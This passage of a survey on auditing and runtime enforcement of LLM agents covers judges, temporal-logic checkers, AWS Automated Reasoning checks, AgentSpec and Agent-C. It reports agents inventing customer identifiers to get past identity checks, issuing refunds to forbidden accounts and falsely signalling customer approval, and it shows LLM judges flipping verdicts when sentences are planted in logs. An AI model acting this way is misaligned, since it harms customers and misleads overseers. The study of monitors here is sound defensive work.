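The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and the logs came from games and puzzles, not commercial products. Events in a real customer-service log are vaguer than "load package 7", so they would probably be harder to label.

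### Newer judges on long logs

Tests from 2026 suggest that newer judges still have trouble with long records. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), judges had to pick the better of two agent runs. Their accuracy was fairly stable on records of up to about 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply beyond 32,000, where several did worse than chance. They also tended to overlook a violation at the end of a run if the agent had behaved well until then. On the longest quarter of the records in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), judges lost more accuracy at locating the first error than at judging individual steps. The leading models lost less accuracy than smaller open ones.

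Judges can also fail on rules that don't involve the order of events. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with a system that runs coded checks, such as whether an agent called a forbidden tool. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was given the full conversation with every tool call, as well as the source code of the checks. It still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the system found in more than 2,000 records. When it was also given the servers' own logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. With only 27 violations, the miss rate is uncertain (the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is about 25% to 65%), but the result suggests that having a judge read the code for a check is less reliable than running it.

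The wording of a log can also change a judge's verdict. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who developed RAS-Eval, a security test for agents, tried four changes to the records of 800 agent runs without altering what the agents had done: adding a sentence claiming that the run was secure, adding one claiming that it was insecure, shortening the record, and deleting the agent's reasoning. At least one change reversed the judge's verdict on security in 25% of the runs, and in 41% for a judge that could use tools to inspect the files. Some of these reversals may have come from ordinary randomness in the judges' answers.

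Fu and colleagues' checker evaluates LTL formulas using only the tool calls and selected facts about the computer. The changes didn't affect these inputs, so the checker's verdicts were certain to stay the same, and they did. This doesn't prove that the verdicts were right, but it is useful in an audit that an agent can't influence the checker through what it writes about itself. TRAC is only partly protected in this way, because its labeller is a language model that may read the agent's text.

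### Judges with tools and judges that write code

A judge with tools can search a long log instead of reading all of it at once. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentHorizon* on recordings of people using computers. The recordings had a median length of 121 steps, and the judge had to decide whether the person in each one had followed a given instruction. Instructions that didn't match the recording were hard to spot because they came from closely related tasks. In one case, the instruction was to draw a triangle in a logo, but the person drew a pentagon, then coloured and exported it correctly.

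The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successful and unsuccessful recordings, so guessing would score 50%. On the harder set of recordings, the results were:

| Judge | Reads everything at once | Uses tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% |

Tools helped GPT-5.5 a great deal and made the two smaller models worse. Even with tools, GPT-5.5 rejected 28% of the successful recordings. These were screen recordings, not text logs, so part of the difficulty was reading images. The test still weakens the case for TRAC somewhat, because it shows that the best models can improve a lot when allowed to investigate, which Alamdari and colleagues did not let their judges do.

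The next step is to let a model write the checking program. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the instructions for 222 agent tasks and asked for a program that would accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. It then ran each program on hidden examples. The score was the percentage of valid solutions accepted plus the percentage of invalid ones rejected, minus 100, so a program that always gave the same answer would score 0. The models scored between 10.6 and 62.1. The best, GPT-6 Astra, rejected 95% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 67% of the valid ones.

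All 19 models had this weakness. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, about nine in ten wrong rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task. In a banking task, for example, GPT-6 Astra's list of permitted operations omitted a harmless query that the bank's rules allowed, so its program rejected all nine valid solutions. The model had never confirmed that the program would accept a complete, correct solution.

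The task in *VerifierBench* was harder than the one TRAC's logic program performs, because the model had to work out the rules from the instructions. In the TRAC experiments, people wrote the formulas or a program converted them from an existing formal language. Running a rule is easier than settling what it should be. Alamdari and colleagues suggest code written by language models as a direction for future work, and it would fit well into their design if a person approved the code before the audit. Yin and colleagues' advice also applies to LTL formulas, which auditors should test first on a log that certainly complies and then on logs that comply in other ways.

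Checks that people have tested carefully do better. In *OpenComputer* (2026), coded checks agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for an LLM judge that could request extra screenshots. The checks could read the exact state of an application, while the judge had to infer it from the screen.

### Reading labels from tool calls, and rules that nobody wrote

For many rules, an auditor doesn't need the labelling model. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) write temporal rules about tool calls, and the log already records each call's name, arguments and results in structured form. An auditor can therefore check a rule such as "every search must eventually lead to a citation" without a language model. Elkoussy and Perez treat the log as finished, so a search without a later citation counts as a violation.

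The language can also compare an agent's answer with its evidence. In one example, two agents give the same correct answer to a question about a program's code. The first searched the code and read the relevant file, while the second answered from memory. The second agent breaks a rule that every file or function named in the answer must appear in an earlier tool result. This rule would catch an agent relying on outdated memory before it gives a wrong answer.

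Elkoussy and Perez combine the results into a compliance score, the weighted share of rules that the agent followed. Two auditors who agree on every violation could still give the same log different scores if they choose different weights. In tests of seven models on 12 kinds of workflow, every model did worst on the rules about the overall order of its tool calls, so order is worth auditing whether or not a language model is good at judging it.

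Even structured logs contain only what the software recorded. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, an agent runs a script with a harmless name, and the script creates an unauthorised folder that a later step deletes. Neither the tool calls nor the final state of the computer reveals the violation. Fu and colleagues therefore record the facts needed to check each rule while the agent is running. When they removed these observations, the share of attacks that their checker counted as successful fell from 94% to 47%. For attacks hidden in a tool's own code, the share fell from 100% to zero.

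The remaining weakness is the list of rules, which can miss faults and flag acceptable runs. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compared LLM judges with a program that applied eight fixed rules to agent logs. The program caught every fault of four types and none of the other two, because no rule covered them. An added rule about the required sequence of tool calls caught all 50 cases in which an agent had used the wrong tool, with no false alarms on the clean test runs. But it also flagged 27 of 47 other agent runs that had passed a separate check, apparently because those agents had reached the right result by a route that the rule's author had not thought of.

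## Translating written policy into logic: Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Someone has to write the formulas before any of these audits can start, and few airlines or personnel departments employ logicians. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which uses language models to do most of this work. A customer uploads a policy document, the service turns it into logical rules, and a program checks a chatbot's answers against them. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, first version November 2025) explains how the service works and reports its test results. One of the paper's examples is an airline chatbot that wrongly promises a refund, as Air Canada's did.

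The rules contain no temporal operators. They connect facts about a single case, such as how long an employee has worked and whether they qualify for leave. The service therefore suits questions about what a policy allows, not about the order in which an agent acted.

### From a document to rules

The service splits the document into passages. For each passage, a language model picks out the statements it can express in logic and writes variables and rules for them. If a rule has a syntax error, the model receives the error and rewrites the rule. The service then combines the results and merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. Without this step, "tenure" in one chapter and "months of service" in another would remain unrelated variables. From a 274-page document, the service produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

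AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, part of the service's documentation, gives a small example. Full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months are eligible for parental leave:

`(full_time and months > 12) implies eligible`

Each variable also has an English description, which the language models use later to interpret people's questions. AWS recommends describing `months` as the number of complete months of continuous employment. That description is clear but doesn't quite fit the rule. Someone who has worked for 12 months and three weeks has worked for more than 12 months but completed only 12, so the formula doesn't make them eligible.

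A human reviewer is supposed to catch such errors. The reviewer can read the rules as "if ... then" sentences, which the service builds from fixed templates so that no language model can distort them. A program flags contradictory rules and unused variables. A "fidelity report" links each rule to the sentences it came from and scores how completely and accurately the rules represent the document. The service can also generate example cases from the rules so that the reviewer can judge whether the outcomes make sense.

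### What the solver does

When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises and a claim. Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks if they qualify for parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. The premises are `full_time` and `months = 18`, and the claim is `eligible`.

A satisfiability solver then checks the claim. The solver searches for values of the variables that make every formula in a set true at once. If such values exist, the formulas are satisfiable, and the solver can return the values as an example. Otherwise, the formulas are unsatisfiable. AWS uses an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which can also handle arithmetic conditions such as `months > 12`.

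The solver tests whether the claim must be true by searching for a case in which it is false, here a full-time employee with 18 months' service who is not eligible. The rule makes such a case impossible, so the claim follows from the policy and the verdict is "valid". If the claim can't be true, the verdict is "invalid". If it could be true or false, the verdict is "satisfiable", and the solver returns one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false.

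| Employee | Chatbot's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | Eligible | valid |
| Full-time, 18 months | Not eligible | invalid |
| 18 months, hours not mentioned | Eligible | satisfiable |
| Full-time, 3 months | Eligible | satisfiable |

The last verdict is surprising. An and colleagues themselves give a similar answer as an example of "invalid". But the formula covers only people who are eligible and doesn't exclude anyone else. To get the expected verdict, the policy also needs the converse:

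`eligible implies (full_time and months > 12)`

Most readers would take the English sentence to mean both. The missing half does little harm if the firm shows customers only "valid" answers, but a firm that blocks only "invalid" ones would let this answer through. The firm decides which answers to block, because the service only reports its findings.

If the premises contradict the rules, the verdict is "impossible". The service checks for this first, because any claim and its opposite both follow logically from a contradiction.

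Solvers are particularly useful when several conditions interact. In one of An and colleagues' examples, a senior with $35.40 asks whether they can afford to enter a park. Two Claude models from 2025 approved the answer "no" because the ticket costs $35.75 with the senior discount. The solver found that the senior can afford to enter by buying credits. Buying them reduces the discount, but they are so cheap that the total falls to $35.34.

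### One sentence, two formulas

The solver can't check whether a formula matches the words it came from. The service therefore has three language models translate each exchange separately, on the assumption that they are unlikely to make the same mistake. The solver then compares the meanings of the translations. In An and colleagues' default setting, all three translations must agree before the service gives a verdict. If they don't, it reports an ambiguous translation and shows two conflicting translations and a case in which they differ.

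This comparison covers the chatbot's answers but not the policy, which may be ambiguous too. An and colleagues tested the service on the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. Under one clause, passengers may be entitled to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours. The clause doesn't make clear whether this includes passengers who waited and then flew. There are two possible formulas:

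`delay >= 5 implies refund`

`(delay >= 5 and not travelled) implies refund`

Suppose a passenger waits six hours and takes the flight, and the chatbot then says they can have a refund. That answer is valid under the first formula but only satisfiable under the second, or invalid under the second if another rule excludes people who travelled. Three perfect translations of the chatbot's answer would not reveal the problem, because the solver would check them all against the same rule.

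### What "99%" measures

An and colleagues tested the service, using rules that nobody had reviewed, on 563 question-answer pairs based on 59 documents. In 377 pairs, the answer was correct. The other 186 answers should not have passed, mostly because the team had removed a necessary condition or reversed the conclusion. The team ran each example three times, which gave 1,689 decisions.

| Checker | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers approved (of 558) | "Soundness" | Share of approvals that were wrong |
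|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| AWS, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Three LLM judges must agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 7.3% |

The headline figure is "soundness", which An and colleagues define as the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. The service made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, so its soundness was 99.4%. A program that never approved anything would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, so they also report recall, the share of correct answers that the service approved, which was 14.9%.

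They chose soundness because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. But someone reading an approved answer needs to know how often approved answers are wrong, which here was one in 18. On that measure, the service beat the judge with extended thinking by less than two percentage points, while the judge approved more than three times as many correct answers.

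AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy" in its announcement *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). In An and colleagues' table, accuracy in the usual sense (the share of decisions that were right) is 42.4%. Approving every answer would have scored 67%. The service approved only 11% of the answers, and the table doesn't show how many of the remaining 89% the service rejected and how many it left undecided.

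The ten wrong approvals are also a small sample from which to draw conclusions. Each example ran three times, so the ten could come from as few as four different answers. The errors that researchers create by removing conditions may also not resemble the mistakes that chatbots make.

An and colleagues don't regard a withheld approval as a failure, because the chatbot can use the solver's feedback to revise its answer, or a member of staff can take over. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%. The service itself judged which answers were valid, so the increase doesn't prove that the new answers were right. A test on 14 questions that the documents didn't answer provides better evidence. After up to ten rounds of revision, the service approved one of the 14 answers, while three checkers based on LLM judges approved all of them.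 The checks also add a delay of 5 to 15 seconds each on average.

### What human review changed

For the Ryanair policy, An and colleagues compared the automatically written rules with a version that people had spent several hours correcting. On 62 test cases, the corrections raised recall from 25% to 45.5% and reduced the number of wrong approvals from two to zero. But only 18 of the cases should have been rejected, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 15% by the Clopper-Pearson method. The reviewers had also used some of the test cases while correcting the rules.

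The "impossible" verdict helped locate an error in the translation. The policy first denies refunds to anyone who didn't travel although their flight operated, but later grants them to passengers the airline refused to let on board. The language model had turned these into two rules without exceptions, so a passenger denied boarding both was and wasn't entitled to a refund. The solver identified the two conflicting rules, and a person could then add the exception to the general one.

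Contradictions won't show reviewers everything the rules leave out. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the service may mark the claim as valid. It will probably list "fake" among the words it couldn't translate, so a firm has to read that list as well as the verdict.

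### How well newer models translate

The best-known figures on translation are out of date. On Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark for converting descriptions of planning problems into a formal language, GPT-4o's output was well-formed 96.1% of the time but correct only 24.8% of the time. Dantas and colleagues still relied on figures like these in 2026 when they called specification the bottleneck for safe agents. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave newer models about 60 Planetarium problems and let them revise up to twice. GPT-5.5 got 93% right, or 98% if it saw an example first, and Claude Opus 4.7 got them all right. Models may also handle informal language well. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, had six models translate goals written by video game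 testers, and each was right more than 92% of the time.

A planning problem only describes a starting position and a goal. Rules about behaviour over time are harder. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, took 15 requirements from software documents and asked six models for a formula five times each. GPT 5.2 did best, with 83% of its formulas correct, and GPT 5-mini did worst, with 63%. A more specialised tool, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), wrote well-formed formulas 93.7% of the time on its own test set, but only 27.8% had the right meaning. (The general-purpose models in that comparison, all from 2024, did worse.)

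One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements permits a manual override except under two named conditions. Only 17% of the formulas for it were correct. A typical wrong one, simplified, was

`G((mode_on and not condition_1 and not condition_2) implies X override_permitted)`

This permits the override in normal circumstances but doesn't forbid it in the two exceptional ones, so a system that always allowed the override would pass. LawBreaker's green-light formula, which people wrote, lost a prohibition in the same way.

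Laws contain many such exceptions. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. The models translated each rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. Between 45% and 66% of the rules passed. The best repair method raised this to 91% for traffic law and 95% for wildlife law. Exceptions were a recurring problem in the rules that no method could repair, as were thresholds that depend on another fact.

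Passing this test doesn't prove that a formula is right. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version will lack it too, and so will the second formula. AWS's three translators can also mistranslate a rule in the same way. Small error rates add up over a policy with many rules, as labelling errors do over a long log.

### Asking people what they meant

Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, a later paper from AWS, measured the danger of trusting the most popular translation. They generated several candidate formulas for each of 20 security statements and had experts judge the results. In a quarter of the cases, the most common formula was unsafe to enforce. (Automated Reasoning checks require all three translations to agree by default, so this rate doesn't carry over directly.)

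One statement required all requests to a payment service to be "authenticated". The loosest formula accepted any valid credential. Stricter ones required both sides to present certificates, and the strictest also required either a signed token or an approved network address. Acar and Goldweber's method arranges the candidate formulas by strictness. It starts with a strict formula that satisfies the statement and uses a language model to judge whether the extra cases allowed by a looser one would also satisfy it. The search stops when the model rejects those cases. If the model rejects them wrongly, the rule will be stricter than necessary, which is better than too loose for a rule that a firm will enforce. The method's choices were safe for all 20 statements, although a check of another 152 found at least three formulas that were too weak.

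The cases where the candidates disagree also show what to ask the policy's author. *ClarifySTL* (2026) translates competing formulas back into English, has a language model find the differences, and asks the user about the phrase that caused them. Newcomb and Ochoa describe an older tool, nl2spec, that shows which phrase produced which part of a formula, so the user can correct one part without rewriting the rest. Clarification seems to help. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), each of the twelve unclear requirements led to a single formal version once someone had clarified it.

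For the Ryanair clause, the question would be whether passengers who took the delayed flight can still claim a refund. A manager can answer that without knowing formal logic. The chatbot shouldn't ask the passenger, who can say whether they travelled but can't decide what the policy means.

### Exact rules that miss the point

A formula can match a rule's text exactly and still miss the rule's purpose. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call one version of this problem the "formalism trap". They argue that no mathematical definition captures the full meaning of a concept such as fairness, because its meaning depends on procedure and context and is open to political dispute. For example, American regulators use an "80% rule" to detect discrimination in hiring, and researchers have turned it into a formula that compares how often different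 groups succeed. The formula leaves out the legal steps that follow a failed comparison, in which the employer can argue that its test is necessary for the job and the applicant can reply that a less discriminatory test would work equally well.

A leave policy is much easier to formalise than fairness, but it can go wrong in a similar way. If a payroll error ends an employee's contract for a week in her eleventh month, her continuous employment restarts from zero, and under the formula she must wait another 12 months to be eligible. A personnel manager would probably grant the leave anyway, since the 12-month rule is presumably meant to exclude new recruits.

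Expert review is the usual answer to this objection, and it worked well for Ryanair's unclear clauses. Researchers have also checked specifications for airline and retail agents by hand. But a reviewer who only compares the formula with the document will approve a faithful translation of a bad clause. AWS's fidelity report has the same limitation, because it scores the rules against the source text.

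Test cases come closer to testing whether a rule serves its purpose. Experts can decide what should happen to the employee with the payroll error before they see the program's verdict, and auditors of agents can do the same with whole traces. If the verdict is unacceptable, the firm can change the rule or leave that decision to a person, as the auditors of hospital disclosures did with terms that needed judgement. Test cases cover only situations that someone has thought of, although a solver can suggest others.

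Publishing the specification lets more people look for such cases. Selbst and colleagues object to fixing disputed concepts in code without a transparent process. A firm that publishes its formulas at least lets employees and customers challenge its reading of the policy. AWS stores each customer's rules in that customer's own account, so outsiders can see them only if the firm shares them. AWS also gives each released set of rules a version number and prevents later changes to that version. If the firm logs the version number with each answer, an auditor can establish which reading of the five-hour clause applied when the chatbot promised a refund.

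## Blocking an agent's actions while it runs

A firm can correct a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent's mistakes are harder to undo because the agent may already have transferred money. Some developers therefore use runtime enforcement to block any action that would break a rule. The agent's response to a block also matters, because it may go back and complete a required step it skipped, abandon the customer's request, or find another way to break the rules.

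### Rules with a trigger, a condition and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a language for writing such rules. One of their examples applies to an agent that can move a user's money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent is about to make a transfer, AgentSpec checks whether the recipient is a family member. If not, it asks the user to approve the transfer. Other rules can stop the task, carry out a fixed action, or tell the language model which rule it was about to break so that it can plan again.

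The condition is a short Python function that serves as the labelling function. It can examine everything the agent has done so far, but the language has no operators for the order of events, so for a rule such as "identify the customer before showing an order", the programmer has to write a function that searches the history.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The paper's headline figure is over 90%, which fits the data only if two categories are excluded. In those two, the agent's programs did not contain the requested fault. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless. They included no ordinary coding tasks, so the test doesn't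 show how often the rules would interrupt normal work.

The second agent controlled a household robot and received instructions such as "pour a mug of water onto a laptop". Without the rules, it carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With the rules, it carried out none, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which allows pouring only onto listed objects such as houseplants, prevented 96 of the dangerous cases.

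The third was Apollo, the driving software that LawBreaker tested. Wang and colleagues ran Apollo with AgentSpec in eight scenes where it had previously broken a traffic law, crashed or got stuck, and it passed all eight. One rule sets a following distance of 10 metres whenever the vehicle ahead is closer than that. The scenes and the rules came from an earlier tool for repairing Apollo's driving, so the test mainly shows that AgentSpec can apply known fixes.

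Checking a condition took one to three milliseconds, while a full run took about 25 seconds for the coding agent and about 10 seconds for the household agent. The delay is much longer if a person has to approve the action or a language model has to reconsider it.

OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, could also write the rules, but some were crude. Its rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. Its driving rules prevented five of the eight failures, in some cases by making the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres.

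### Checking the order of actions with a solver

Rules about the order of actions are common in customer service. Researchers often test them on tau-bench, a benchmark that simulates the service desks of an online shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent gets a policy document and tools for looking up and changing records. The agent completes a task if the database ends up in the correct state, which may mean refusing a request and leaving the records unchanged. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

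Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a program called Agent-C to enforce such policies. The shop's agent must confirm who the customer is before doing anything else. In simplified form, the rule for looking up an order is:

```
before get_order_details(order):
    find_user_id_by_email returned a user
    and that user owns the order
```

The trace may not show who owns the order, so Agent-C looks this up in the shop's database.

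Before the agent makes a call, Agent-C adds the call to the trace and uses a satisfiability solver to search for a continuation of the trace that would satisfy all the rules. If none exists, the verdict would become "violated", so Agent-C discards the call.

Rules that require a later action need another check. Suppose an agent must close every file it opens. While the agent is still working, it could always close the file later, so the solver can't reject a call for breaking this rule. Agent-C checks the rule again when the agent tries to finish. If a file is still open, Agent-C ends the session with an error, but it can't make the agent take the required action.

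With an open-weight model, which a firm can download and run itself, Agent-C intervenes while the model is writing a tool call. The model writes the tool's name and then the arguments, one at a time. Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type and sends the completed call to the solver. If the solver rejects the call, Agent-C deletes it, including the tool's name, and makes the model less likely to choose that tool again. A model that tried to open an order before identifying the customer might then choose the tool for identifying them.

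Agent-C can't steer closed models such as GPT-5 in this way, because their providers don't reveal the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Instead, it waits for the complete call and, if the solver rejects it, discards the call and sends the whole prompt again. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on a small open model, Qwen3 8B. Resending the prompt produced 67% more output tokens per step than steering in the retail tasks, and more than twice as many in the airline tasks. The agent also completed fewer tasks when the prompt was resent.

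Under both methods, Agent-C never lets the forbidden call through. It stops after a fixed number of attempts and records an error message, which the model can read before trying something else.

### What Agent-C changed

Kamath and colleagues added 34 tasks in which the customer asks for something forbidden, such as cancelling another person's order. Over all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised conformance, the share of tasks without a violation, from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (Both companies have since released stronger models.) The added tasks lowered the scores without Agent-C. Claude followed the rules in 93% of the ordinary retail tasks but only 24% of those with a hostile customer. In one, it tried to send a refund to the customer's PayPal account, although its instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card.

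On the ordinary tasks, Agent-C also raised the safe success rate, which is the share of tasks that an agent completes without breaking a rule:

| Model | Tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Safe success without Agent-C | Safe success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
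| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | Retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | Airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

A task doesn't count as a safe success if the agent completes it after skipping the identity check, but it does if Agent-C blocks the early lookup and the agent then identifies the customer and completes the task. Qwen3 32B broke the rules far more often than the leading models, so its safe success rate had more room to improve.

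The 100% conformance follows from the design, because a program that blocks every forbidden call will always conform to its own rules, whether or not those rules capture the shop's policy. Labelling is a weak point here too. The policy requires the customer's approval before certain changes, and the agent records this approval by calling a tool named `action_confirmed`. If the agent calls the tool when the customer hasn't agreed, the trace satisfies the formula even though the agent has broken the policy.

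Kamath and colleagues also tested two other guards with the open models. On the retail tasks with Qwen3 32B, AgentSpec reached 84% conformance and a 37% safe success rate. DynaGuard, a language model that checks each action against the policy in English, reached 77% conformance, but its safe success rate was 10%, well below the 26% for the agent with no guard. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec's safe success rate was 39%, slightly higher than Agent-C's.

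Agent-C was slower than AgentSpec. Qwen3 32B took an average of 480 seconds to run an ordinary task with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no guard.

### Many blocked actions, few safe successes

A later study on the same benchmark, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict these results. It tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three designs. In the first, the model's tool calls ran without being checked. In the second, the model wrote a plan before each action and then acted as a verifier that could reject the action and give a reason. The third added the policy's rules to the verifier's instructions. Three runs of each task gave 2,970 conversations.

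This table shows the safe success rate, with the share of all completed tasks in brackets:

| Model | Tasks | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with policy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Airline | 0.0% (22.7%) | 0.7% (25.3%) | 0.0% (23.3%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Retail | 0.0% (21.2%) | 0.0% (20.0%) | 0.6% (21.5%) |
| GLM-4-9B | Airline | 0.7% (28.7%) | 5.3% (26.0%) | 4.7% (25.3%) |
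| GLM-4-9B | Retail | 2.6% (4.9%) | 4.4% (5.5%) | 2.9% (5.5%) |

In the retail tasks, the verifier caught 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant proposals, yet almost every task the agent completed still involved at least one violation. The designs with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the simplest design, an overhead that Sah and colleagues call the "verifier tax".

The most common violation was an invented customer identifier. In one retail task, a customer who wanted to change a delivery address was reluctant to share personal details and asked for another way to verify their identity. The agent searched for a customer named "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The search tool accepted this, the agent completed the task, and the benchmark counted it as a success. This type of violation occurred in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations.

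That figure may be too high. Sah and colleagues' definition also covers any identifier that the agent didn't get from the system's own data. If their auditing script applied that definition literally, it would have flagged a real order number that a customer had typed.

### What the result means for formal enforcement

In Sah and colleagues' results, agents almost never succeeded safely without a verifier. With one, GLM-4-9B's safe successes on the airline tasks rose from one conversation in 150 to seven or eight. The results therefore don't show that blocking makes agents less likely to succeed safely.

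A rejection alone made little difference to how often agents completed their tasks. In the two designs with a verifier, agents completed 21.3% of the tasks with no rejection or tool error, and 18.7% of those with a rejection but no tool error. Tool errors, such as badly formed calls, made a larger difference. Agents completed 13.1% of the tasks with only tool errors and 7.7% of those with both. Sah and colleagues stress that agents seldom recover after a rejection, but these agents seldom completed a task even without one.

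Some rejections worked as intended. In one airline task, a customer wanted a full refund and insisted that they had booked ten hours earlier. The booking record showed that more than a day had passed, and the policy ruled out a refund. The verifier stopped the agent as it was about to cancel the flight and issue the refund. The agent then explained the policy and transferred the customer to staff, which was the correct outcome.

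The verifier was a prompted language model, not a formal monitor, and the same small model also acted as the agent. Its instructions required it to approve every tool that searches for a customer, because the agent needs such a search to establish the customer's identity. But the agents invented names and postcodes when they made these searches. The 94.1% therefore probably describes the violations that the verifier was told to look for, not all those that the auditing script later counted.

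Unlike a strict monitor, the study's system also carried out the third proposal if the verifier rejected three in a row. This affected only 28 conversations. When Sah and colleagues recounted the results as if the third rejection had ended the task, the number of completed tasks fell by one.

Most of the extra token use also seems to come from the design, which required the model to write a plan and a verdict at every turn, even when nothing was wrong. AgentSpec's conditions are ordinary code and use no tokens unless a rule calls a language model.

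Sah and colleagues' own remedy is close to a formal specification. They propose a "strict grounding gate", a program that rejects any identifier that doesn't appear in an earlier tool result. For a shop, the rule would also have to accept details from the customer:

```
for all call, id:
    uses(call, id) implies
        there is an earlier step at which
        a tool returned id or the customer typed id
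```

This rule would have blocked the search for John Doe. It resembles the AgentLTL rule that every file an agent names must appear in an earlier tool result. A program can check this rule without understanding the conversation, but the check shows only where an identifier came from, so a customer could still type someone else's email address.

Formal monitors enforce only the rules someone has written, and the study exposes the risk in this. Agent-C's rule for looking up an order requires a successful search for a user who owns the order. If the agent guessed the owner's email address correctly, the search would succeed and Agent-C would let it open the order, even though the customer had given no proof of identity. To prevent this, whoever writes the rules would have to add the grounding condition.

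Blocking also can't make up for a weak agent. Even with Agent-C, GPT-5 safely completed only 43% of the airline tasks. A firm that counts only blocked actions could miss this, so it should also measure how many tasks the agent completes safely.

Qwen3 8B's safe success rate on the retail tasks rose from 11% to 42% with Agent-C, while the rate for GLM-4-9B, a model of similar size, barely changed with a prompted verifier. These results can't be compared directly because the teams defined violations differently and used different models to play the customer, and Sah and colleagues limited the length of conversations.

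### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence for these findings in their review of research on safe agents. They ran eight searches across six databases in late May 2026 and found 71 different records. One reviewer excluded 24 of them after reading the titles and abstracts, and another nine after reading the full texts, which left 38 studies.

In September, three of the authors repeated the searches to test this selection. They agreed on 32 of the 37 records they found. Eleven studies that met the criteria were missing from the review, and ten of these had been available in May. All three authors would have excluded three of the studies that the review included. Nobody checked the data that the reviewer had taken from each study, and at least one entry is wrong. The review lists Agent-C's overhead as "not quantified", although Kamath and colleagues report its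 running times.

For the grading, Dantas and colleagues adapted GRADE, a system from medicine with four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Each claim starts at "high" and drops one level for each of four problems:

- The studies have weaknesses, such as testing only one family of models.
- Their results conflict.
- The tests differ too much from real use.
- The evidence is thin, for example because it comes from a single study.

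Seven of the nine main claims dropped three levels to "very low", meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The claim about the verifier tax lost one level because Sah and colleagues reported their 94% and 5% figures without confidence intervals, one because tau-bench covers a narrow set of tasks, and one because nobody had replicated the study.

The claim deserves its low grade, and it is also wrong as worded. Dantas and colleagues write that "Enforcement reduces SSR" (the safe success rate), but in Sah and colleagues' results the rate stayed about the same or rose. Dantas and colleagues also suggest that agents invented identifiers because the monitor had blocked the legitimate route, but the John Doe search happened in the design with no verifier.

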